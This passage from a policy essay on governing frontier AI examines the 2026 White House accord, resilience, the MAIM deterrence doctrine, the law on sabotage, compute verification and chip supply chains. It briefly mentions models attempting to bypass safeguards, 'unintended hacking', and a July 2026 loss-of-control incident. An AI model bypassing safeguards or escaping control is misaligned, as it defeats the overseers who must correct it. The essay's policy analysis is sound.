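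But distrust is a reason to insist on verification, and it doesn't reduce the danger. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, American leadership would help only if American systems could contain the damage. McBride and Thierer worry less about this because they think fears of catastrophe are overblown. They wrote in January 2025, eighteen months before the Hugging Face incident, and their case is weaker for anyone whom the incident persuaded to take those fears more seriously.

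### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, is a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon.

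The accord sets out four layers of checks, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the administration met the companies on 3 December and announced dates for them.

| Layer | Date announced in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
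| Internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, during training and deployment | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Who decides whether the controls are good enough |
| An internal team that checks the controls and has faults corrected | 31 December 2026 | How much authority the team has over product staff |
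| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Qualifications, methods and publication of results |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What it must do about a serious finding |

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and listed companies already work in much this way, with managers running the controls and others checking them. The arrangement may also stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. However, banks and listed companies answer to a regulator, while the accord names no supervising agency, sets no penalty and doesn't require companies to publish their audits.

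Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compares the accord with the pledges that many of the same companies made to President Biden in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew they would not be enough and followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Sanger thinks the new accord goes further in one respect, by committing companies to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm. But the accord's text mentions only a partnership with an auditor or evaluator, so a company could comply without embedding outside experts.

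Connor Martin applies a stricter standard, that of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), where he was deputy director. CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and can approve them on conditions, which by law must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The pact uses the firmer "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards.

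CFIUS enforces its agreements, and in 2024 it disclosed a $60 million fine against T-Mobile for failing to protect and report on sensitive data as agreed. The committee can set such terms because a foreign buyer needs its clearance to keep what it has bought. Developers need no clearance to train a model, and Sanger observes that they need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release a model trained there. Copying the wording of CFIUS agreements would therefore do little unless Congress also let an agency withhold something developers need.

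Martin also doubts that the accord changes the companies' incentives. A company will move money, staff and chips from improving its products to improving safety only if safety failures would hurt it more than falling behind. Anthropic reportedly made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so it depends on growth to pay its bills.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which supports the accord, suggests that because the commitments are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that breaks them. The September wording would make a weak case, since a company that "believes" it should do something has promised little. The December dates help because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. It is unclear whether the FTC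 would act, since its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, serves on the president's AI task force.

Cato, which generally favours light regulation, finds two further gaps. A new frontier laboratory that never signed the accord would have no obligations under it, unless courts came to treat the accord as the standard of reasonable care. The government also has not said which sanctions it might use or when, which worries Cato because the administration has already used a severe one. In June 2026 it invoked export controls to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's most powerful models. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, calls this a de facto ban. Anthropic withdrew the models, and the government let them return on 1 July.

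The episode shows that Washington can already stop an American company within days, without a treaty or a new safety law, but also that this power is unpredictable when no published rule governs it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration met the leading companies in August to clear up confusion over its rules for frontier models, but kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. Because foreign governments cannot read the rulebook, it cannot reassure them about American AI.

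The signatories accept that it may "make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord cannot work without binding enforcement or federal oversight. Representative Ro Khanna wants auditors to report to a federal agency. Trump's task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report to the president. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it may consider whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts by models to bypass safeguards. California, New York and Illinois already require incident reports.

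### Resilience

All these measures try to make developers behave better, but none reaches developers in other countries. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They want institutions to reform, and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their position is between those who expect superintelligence to remake society and those who would leave things as they are. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will absorb it more slowly, and that how fast they do so will set the pace of its effects.

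Resilience means a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. An earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), argues that attackers who use AI still have to get through other defences, which governments can strengthen directly. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Trying to confine AI to a few companies, the essay argues, instead creates single points of failure and leaves everyone unprepared when the technology gets out.

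The approach doesn't need the consent of a dominant state or company, so it can go ahead after one withdraws. A hospital that has fixed its software is harder to attack, whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese model or a stolen one. In the July incident, stronger defences at Hugging Face would have helped whether or not any law covered OpenAI's tests. A country such as Norway or Kenya can start this work alone, and the work is useful even if the worst fears about AI prove wrong.

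How well resilience works depends on how much time defenders have to adapt. Harmful uses of AI can spread faster than useful ones because attackers do not have to wait for institutions such as banks to reorganise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If that gap lasts, defenders have years to adapt. If it closes, they may face systems that find weaknesses faster than any institution can repair them, and nobody has shown how a society could be resilient against an AI that outperforms it at everything. Resilience is therefore good protection against misuse and limited accidents, but relying on it to prevent the outcome that Scher and colleagues fear most is a gamble.

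### From acquiescence to force

A government that learns a rival will soon have far more powerful AI might decide that stronger hospitals are not enough. It can accept the situation, negotiate limits before the rival deploys the system, or try to stop the project.

States have sometimes accepted a shift in power toward a rival. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to prevent it from building atomic and then hydrogen bombs, and Britain gave way to the United States as the leading power without a war. Most small countries would have no choice but to accept such a shift. Negotiators would have to settle when a system may operate and for what purposes, and each side would need proof that the other was complying.

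A government trying to coerce another state can start with sanctions, which helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal. It can then move to covert operations, such as the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, and finally to military attack, as when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Sanctions and sabotage tend to delay a determined state more than stop it, and sanctions hurt large, rich countries least. Every step also risks provoking a stronger response than the government intended.

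### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The aim of deterrence is to make coercion unnecessary by threatening it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a version for AI. They named it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

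According to this argument, a state that builds superintelligence can use it to dominate every other state, or can lose control of it and endanger them all. Other states therefore have reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They also have the means, because frontier AI depends on large data centres, a lot of electricity, specialised staff and complex software, all of which are vulnerable to attack. Each great power knows that the others would disable a bid for dominance, so none of them makes one.

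Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that something like mutual deterrence already exists between the great powers, and that governments should keep it stable. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate AI could respond, in order of severity, with spying, covert interference, open cyberattack or physical strikes on data centres. They recommend that governments make this sequence clear to one another, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections that reveal as little as possible. They also want to keep chips and models away from terrorists and strengthen American industry. Their plan does not require a treaty, but rivals would still have to talk to each other.

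The threat works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time and are able to stop it, and if the state concerned believes that they would. That state must also know which actions would bring an attack and trust that it will be safe if it avoids them, since otherwise it gains nothing by holding back.

To deter a bid for dominance, a threat to disable a data centre has to be far more reliable than a threat to destroy a country. Suppose a government values dominance at 9 and the loss of its project at 1, and let *s* be the probability that rivals stop it. A bid is worth 9(1 − *s*) − *s* on average, or 9 − 10*s*, so holding back is the better choice only if *s* exceeds 90 per cent. If the loss were 1,000, to represent national destruction under nuclear deterrence, a probability of just under 1 per cent would be enough. The numbers are invented, but a larger loss would lower the required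 probability whatever values were chosen.

### Criticisms and replies

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the nuclear comparison soon after the strategy appeared, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM is a threat to attack a rival to stop it from acquiring something, which is closer to preventive war. American leaders considered preventive strikes on the Soviet nuclear programme and decided against them.

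The trigger is also unclear. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a "bid for dominance" may be mistaken for another commercial product. Hendrycks and his co-authors particularly emphasize the point when AI systems conduct AI research by themselves, each generation building a better one. By late 2026 companies were well on the way there, but people still directed the work, so a government would have to choose a threshold within a gradual change. Wagman's proposal that Washington and Beijing agree on warning signs in advance would help MAIM as much as it would help an agreement.

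In 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold stressed the related problem of visibility. A government that cannot see inside a rival's laboratory may miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Deterrence needs better evidence than diplomacy does, because a mistake could start a war.

Sabotage might not achieve much either. Developers can keep copies of a model in several places, and their staff remember how they built it. Damaging a data centre might delay a programme by some months, but the attacker would then have to strike again at a better-protected target. Fear of sabotage would also push each side to hide its work and hurry, which is the opposite of what safety researchers want.

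Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. A covert operation works best if the victim mistakes it for a fault, but then the victim learns nothing about the rival's resolve. An open attack makes that resolve clear but puts the victim's leaders under pressure to retaliate. If both countries have nuclear weapons, neither can be sure where the exchange would end.

Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticisms in the essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that deterrence has never required perfect information or precise red lines, and that some doubt about a rival's reaction can encourage caution. They also argued that the alternatives to MAIM are worse, because an unrestrained race leaves the danger in place and a treaty without verification depends on trust that does not exist.

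The reply is partly right. Vague nuclear threats did restrain both sides in the Cold War, but the penalty behind them was enormous, and the calculation above shows why the same vagueness is a bigger drawback here. MAIM probably does make a sudden, visible, government-led rush to superintelligence riskier for whoever tries it. It offers little against gradual commercial progress, and nothing against misuse or the kind of accident that happened in July. Only a few states could make the threat. Katzke and Futerman start from the same fear of attack and conclude that the two powers should cooperate, which MAIM allows. Fear of sabotage could be one reason they negotiate.

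### Would sabotage be lawful self-defence?

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack.

Many states and lawyers accept that a government may use force to stop an attack that is clearly about to happen. The usual test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might produce a dangerous system in a year, which its owner might then use against others, falls well short of this test.

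Attacking to prevent a more distant threat has much less support. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. A UN panel concluded in 2004 that a state facing a threat that is not imminent should take its evidence to the Council. State practice has since become less consistent. Few governments protested when Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and the United States told the Council that it had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 in collective self-defence with Israel. Such cases make it easier for a government to invoke self-defence over AI, but they haven't changed the text of the UN Charter, and many international lawyers rejected the American claim.

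The law is less settled on sabotage that causes no physical damage. Lawyers usually judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an influential but unofficial study of the law on cyber operations, records that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed on whether it was an armed attack. An operation that only slowed a computer system might not count as force, but it could still be unlawful interference in another country's affairs.

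When a state breaches an international obligation, another state may sometimes respond with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be illegal. Countermeasures must not involve force. Without an agreement, a country that trains a very powerful model on its own territory has generally breached no obligation. A treaty would create one, but only for its members. The self-defence clause in the middle-power agreement does not remove this limit, because its signatories cannot change the rights of states that never signed.

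The Security Council has a wider power to treat a situation as a threat to international peace and order sanctions or force before any attack takes place. It could use this power against most countries, but not against the United States or China, which hold vetoes.

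## Whether an actor outside the rules can still be monitored

A government needs to know what a rival is building in order to deter it, impose sanctions on it or bargain with it. Inspectors can check this while an agreement holds. After a withdrawal, the other members have to monitor from outside, and how much they can learn depends on whether a company or a state has left. Officials can still get a court order against a company that defies their country's rules, question its staff and demand records from its electricity supplier, but foreign officials have none of those powers on the territory of a state that has left.

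Nuclear arms control offers two examples of monitoring a state that has stopped cooperating. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. American officials could no longer check the number of warheads on individual missiles, but they still judged from other evidence that Russia had not gone far beyond the limits. North Korea expelled international inspectors at the end of 2002, and for years afterwards outsiders used satellite images to follow activity at its Yongbyon reactor. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall full of uranium centrifuges there, in a building that outsiders had known about without knowing it held a centrifuge plant.

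### Three kinds of method

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to detect data centres or training runs that break agreed limits, sorted by the cooperation each one needs. National technical means, such as satellites and intelligence gathering, need none from the suspected state. Access-dependent methods need its permission, and hardware-dependent methods need chip makers to build new functions into their products. The last column of the table applies this list to a state that has openly left an agreement.

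| Method | What it observes | Main cost | After a state withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National technical means** | | | |
| Satellite and aerial images | Construction, cooling equipment, heat | Images and skilled analysts | Satellites still work; aircraft need access to airspace |
| Energy monitoring | Large, steady electricity use | Grid data, or spying to obtain it | Weaker, because the state controls the grid |
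| Customs records | Movements of chips and equipment | Cooperation between customs services | Works for imports, but not for chips made at home |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Reporting duties for banks | Works for payments through members' banks |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever the staff know | Rewards, legal help, secure channels | Works, at greater risk to the informant |
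| **Access-dependent methods** | | | |
| Data centre inspections | Number and type of chips, activity logs | Staff time, possible loss of secrets | Ends |
| Chip factory inspections | Type and quantity of chips produced | Staff time, possible loss of secrets | Continues only in member states |
| Developer inspections | Code, safety tests, staff concerns | The greatest intrusion of the ten | Continues only in member states |
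| **Hardware-dependent methods** | | | |
| Chip location tracking | Roughly where each chip is | Low for software versions | Ends if the state disconnects its chips |
| Chip-based reporting | Prohibited uses of a chip | Years of development | Doubtful, because the state holds the chips |

To track a chip's location, a server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. According to MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods, current chips do not protect their keys well enough against a state with large resources. A state that withdrew could also disconnect its chips, leaving the other members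 knowing only where the chips had last been. If that state were the United States, it could order Nvidia to stop sharing location data about chips anywhere.

When a state withdraws, some of what its companies own can still be monitored. IFP points out that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of compute in third countries. Host governments that stayed in the agreement could inspect the sites on their territory even if Washington or Beijing withdrew.

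### What outsiders can find

Epoch AI already tracks data centres without any government's permission. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Its researchers find sites through news reports and satellite images, then study building permits and company disclosures, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Cooling equipment is one of the best clues. AI chips produce so much heat that operators put cooling units around the buildings or on the roof, where satellites can photograph them, according to TechSpot. Epoch AI uses these units to estimate how much power the chips use, and then uses the power figure to estimate how much computing they can do.

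The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, uses 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. It also names the Huawei chips that the site probably uses. Other groups would have some trouble repeating these estimates. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

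Smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The estimate is based on a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller data centres look much like other commercial buildings. This is one analysis with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

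Records of chip sales provide another check. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since no single owner is likely to hold all the missing chips. Ownership records don't show where a chip is or what it is used for.

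### A gigawatt data centre after a withdrawal

Suppose that a large state leaves an agreement and builds a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes. Epoch AI (2025) estimates that a facility of this size typically costs around $29 billion. Such projects in the United States take from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI records when site work starts, when it first sees signs of live electrical load, and when the site reaches a gigawatt.

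| Stage | Likely timing | What outsiders would see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Months before work starts | Chip imports and, in some countries, permits and power contracts | The purpose of the site |
| Construction | One to three and a half years | Cleared land, buildings, power lines, cooling equipment | The exact number and type of chips |
| First use | Often before the site is complete | Electrical load and heat | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
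| Training | Days to months | A cooling system working hard | The size of the run, its methods and its safety tests |
| Afterwards | Whenever the developer chooses | A released model, which outsiders can test | An unreleased model and its use inside the company |

The training itself could be over quickly. A site that packed in chips as densely as Huawei's does would have the computing power of roughly 480,000 H100s, and with more efficient chips it might reach a million. At the working speed that Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft treaty, about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100, the site would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in between one and two and a half days. A real run would take longer, because developers seldom give a whole site to one run. Still, outsiders would have a year or more of warning that the state could train a very large model, but perhaps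 no warning that training had begun.

Electricity use might help reveal AI training. According to IFP, training usually draws more power than running a finished model, and its demand rises and falls in large, coordinated peaks. A monitor would need detailed readings to see this, and a state that had withdrawn would probably refuse to supply them. According to Ansari, power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study measures how often such methods raise false alarms.

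Outsiders would also learn little about safety. In IFP's view, state law would not have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 incident, and a foreign government monitoring by satellite would have noticed nothing unusual.

### Looking inside with permission

Only someone with access to the chips or the staff can verify what a data centre has computed. The remaining members would need that access to check on one another, and a state that wanted to rejoin would need a way to prove that it was complying.

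Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting, which resembles an audit of company accounts:

1. Inspectors count the chips at a site and work out how many operations they could perform in a given period.
2. The operator keeps a log of each job, including which chips ran it and for how long.
3. Inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match.
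4. They subtract the confirmed jobs from the total. If the remainder is too small for a prohibited training run, the site has passed.

For example, 20,000 H100s at the same working speed could perform about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the limit is 10²⁵ and inspectors have confirmed 90 per cent of the work, the unexplained remainder is 5.2 × 10²⁴, too little for a violation. After two such months the remainder would be just over 10²⁵. Inspectors therefore have to add up the gaps over time, because a site could pass every monthly check while its unexplained total for the year exceeded the limit.

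Repeating the jobs requires trusted computers that do not yet exist, but inspectors could begin almost immediately with simpler work, such as visiting data centres, counting chips, looking for signs of tampering and installing cameras. The IAEA uses numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container of nuclear material, and inspectors could put similar seals on racks of chips. These visits need many staff, and inspectors would learn more about the hardware than the software. Their findings would also go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it could more than triple within a year of an inspection.

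Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2025, propose a way to check the computing itself without exposing company or military secrets. It has five steps:

1. Both sides inspect each other's data centres and install verification hardware. This can be a security function that some AI chips already have, or a separate device that records traffic on the network.
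2. The hardware turns the code, data and model into cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the original but matches only that original.
3. The operator hands over these strings and keeps everything else at home.
4. Later, the operator sends the real material in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that it matches the strings.
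5. The computers run the agreed tests, some of which the other side may keep secret, and both governments receive only the results.

The neutral data centre solves a problem that stops most inspections of software, because American inspectors would not have to read a Chinese model's code and Chinese officials would not have to trust an American testing laboratory. But the scheme covers only the data centres where both sides have installed the hardware. Harack and colleagues would use satellites and intelligence to find the others, but concede that these methods reveal little about the computing inside. They conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain much harder to verify, because armed forces will not want rivals to examine their equipment.

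Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to see how such methods could support one another. They considered projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A verifier has to establish that the declared chips did what their owner claims, and also that the owner has declared all of them. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence:

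- security functions inside AI chips, which can log what the chips do;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure such things as electricity use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

Each layer of verification, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others, so anyone cheating would have to defeat them all. A withdrawal removes most of this protection. The departing state can disconnect the sensors and recording devices, withhold its chip logs and forbid interviews with people on its territory. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would remain, but Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of both unclear.

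### What exists and what is still a design

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. Inspectors, customs analysts and satellite operators could start work now. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips. In tests on ten model designs, software that recognises AI training from measurements such as power use and network traffic was right 95 per cent of the time. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to mislead it.

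The functions that a treaty would need most are the least developed. Nvidia's H100 chips have a security feature that lets an outsider confirm which code is running, but according to Ansari it does not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which includes all frontier training. Chips that count and report their own operations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If companies began now, governments could start relying on them sometime between about 2032 and 2034.

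Equipment outside the chips might be ready sooner. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and install it in as little as several months of focused work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips so that both sides could examine it later. The device exists only as a schematic design, and the paper leaves the problem of undeclared chips to other work.

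IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world specialise in technical verification, and finds that most of the promising technologies lack a working prototype. A single rack of the latest AI hardware can cost more than $3 million, so most universities cannot afford realistic tests. These sums are small for governments, though. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small, highly secure data centre and up to $345 million for a larger one. The larger one would cost little more than 1 per cent as much as a gigawatt site.

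Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. A government that could not trust a chip's own report might instead accept inspectors stationed permanently beside it. An agreement signed in 2027 would have to depend on people and cameras in this way, so it would lose most of its evidence if a member sent the inspectors home.

### Who could do the monitoring

No existing body both has the right to enter a frontier developer's premises and is independent enough of the governments involved. The table compares the main candidates. Most of them test AI models and have never searched for hidden data centres.

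| Possible monitor | Access | Skill | Independence | Exposure to a withdrawing actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Agreements with developers | High, with limited staff | Part of the US Commerce Department | Complete if the United States withdraws |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers | High, with the largest early budget | Part of the British government | High, because it needs American companies' consent |
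| EU AI Office | Legal power over models on the EU market | Still growing | Independent of both great powers | Trade retaliation, or withdrawal of models from Europe |
| Network of national institutes | No inspection powers of its own | Pooled from its members | Depends on its members | Considerable, because the United States belongs |
| UN-linked agency like the IAEA | Whatever its members grant | None yet, because it does not exist | Potentially the greatest | Loss of funds, and vetoes in the Security Council |
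| Private evaluators | Developers' consent, or public sources | High, in small teams | Depends on who pays them | High for those based in the withdrawing state |
| Whistleblowers | Direct knowledge of the project | Varies | Personal motives | Dismissal or prosecution |

The EU AI Office has the firmest legal position. Under the AI Act it can demand documents and evaluate models that companies sell in the EU. It would keep these powers over American companies if the United States withdrew, but lose them over any company that stopped selling in the EU. The British institute has more experience testing frontier models, but it depends on developers' willingness to share them. An order like the one that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026 could shut out British evaluators immediately unless it exempted them.

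Britain began with more funding than the US or the EU. It committed £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became its institute, and by 2025 the institute advertised a budget of £66 million a year. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and the EU launched its AI Office with about €46.5 million. These figures predate the incidents of 2026, so the gap may have changed. The $84 million a year that IFP recommends for CAISI, the American institute, would roughly match the British institute's 2025 budget.

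IFP also suggests that the network of national institutes should work with similar bodies in countries outside it, including China, to agree on testing methods. This would make it easier for a state to rejoin an agreement, since its experts would already know the procedures. But the network cannot require any developer to cooperate.

Intelligence agencies matter more than any of these bodies for finding hidden data centres. IFP wants American agencies to track foreign AI chips as they track nuclear material in support of the IAEA. If the United States withdrew, the remaining members might lose its intelligence on China and would need to gather their own on the United States. Britain, Canada and most European states depend on American intelligence for their defence and would be reluctant to risk that relationship. Private groups such as Epoch AI can fill some of the gap with commercial images,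 although they too may depend on staff, funders and suppliers in the withdrawing state.

Whistleblowers can report activity that satellites cannot detect, and financial rewards can encourage them to come forward. The American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and in one case three people shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds. A coalition could offer rewards and asylum to employees of a foreign laboratory, but it could not protect them while they remained in their own country. California's whistleblower protections would remain in force if the federal government left an international agreement, but engineers in Beijing would have no comparable protection.

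### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

A fixed limit on compute weakens as training methods improve. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues assumed a threefold improvement each year, but IFP thinks the rate may now be at least tenfold.

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The next table shows how that requirement would fall at each rate, and how long the training would take at a site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

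| FLOP needed | At 3 times a year | At 10 times a year | Time needed at a 10,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | Now | Now | About four months |
| 10²⁵ | In two years | In one year | 12 days |
| 10²⁴ | In four years | In two years | 28 hours |

Such a site would have to escape notice for months today, but for little more than a day in two to four years. Governments could lower the limit each year to keep up, but they would then have to watch far more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They conclude that searches for hidden chips will fail well before monitoring of known chips does.

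Monitoring also gets harder as models become cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates of the annual fall in prices, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. These declines don't directly reduce the computation needed for training, but they let a small hidden cluster run many more copies of a finished model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Most chip-tracking proposals exclude such cards.

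Regulators are also under pressure to raise their compute thresholds. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a fixed threshold covers more and more commercial models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Ansari reports a recommendation to raise this to 10²⁶. That would spare many developers paperwork, but the models it exempts would be more capable every year.

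The growth in training compute helps outside monitors in one respect, because a state that wants the most powerful models will need ever larger data centres, which satellites will continue to show. Other governments can therefore judge whether a state that has withdrawn is preparing to race ahead, which helps them decide how fast to go themselves. They will find it much harder to tell whether that state has secretly built a model with abilities that the others have agreed to forbid.

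## Whether other states can make staying outside costly

Once monitors find that a state outside the rules is preparing to race ahead, a few great powers could attempt sabotage or force. Other states have two main sources of pressure. Several make machines and materials that advanced chip factories need, and many more have customers who pay for AI services. A dominant state can retaliate if they use either.

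### Where AI chips come from

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that the chip supply chain makes a ban on superintelligence enforceable. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, Nvidia designs most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Miotti wrote that members of the agreement could respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence if a country outside it tried to build superintelligence.

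An AI chip crosses several borders on its way to a data centre. Nvidia designs it in the United States, using mostly American software. TSMC builds it up in layers on a silicon wafer, which often comes from Japan. For each layer, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material called photoresist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Japanese companies supply most of the photoresist. ASML's most precise machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, contain German optics and a light source developed in San Diego. TSMC then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest, largely in Japan and Taiwan.

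The chip supply chain has unusually few suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares it with the equipment that nuclear exporters control. Each type of that equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies.

| Country | What it could withhold | When American developers would notice | What would soften the effect |
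|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Finished AI chips | Weeks to a few months | TSMC's factories in Arizona |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | A few months | Micron's output |
| Japan | Photoresist, wafers and coating machines | A few months, through shortages at chip factories | Stocks, then other suppliers |
| Netherlands | New lithography machines, spare parts and servicing | A year or more for machines, sooner for parts | Machines already in use |

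These rough timings assume that a wafer spends about three months in the factory and that chip makers hold a few months' supply of most materials.

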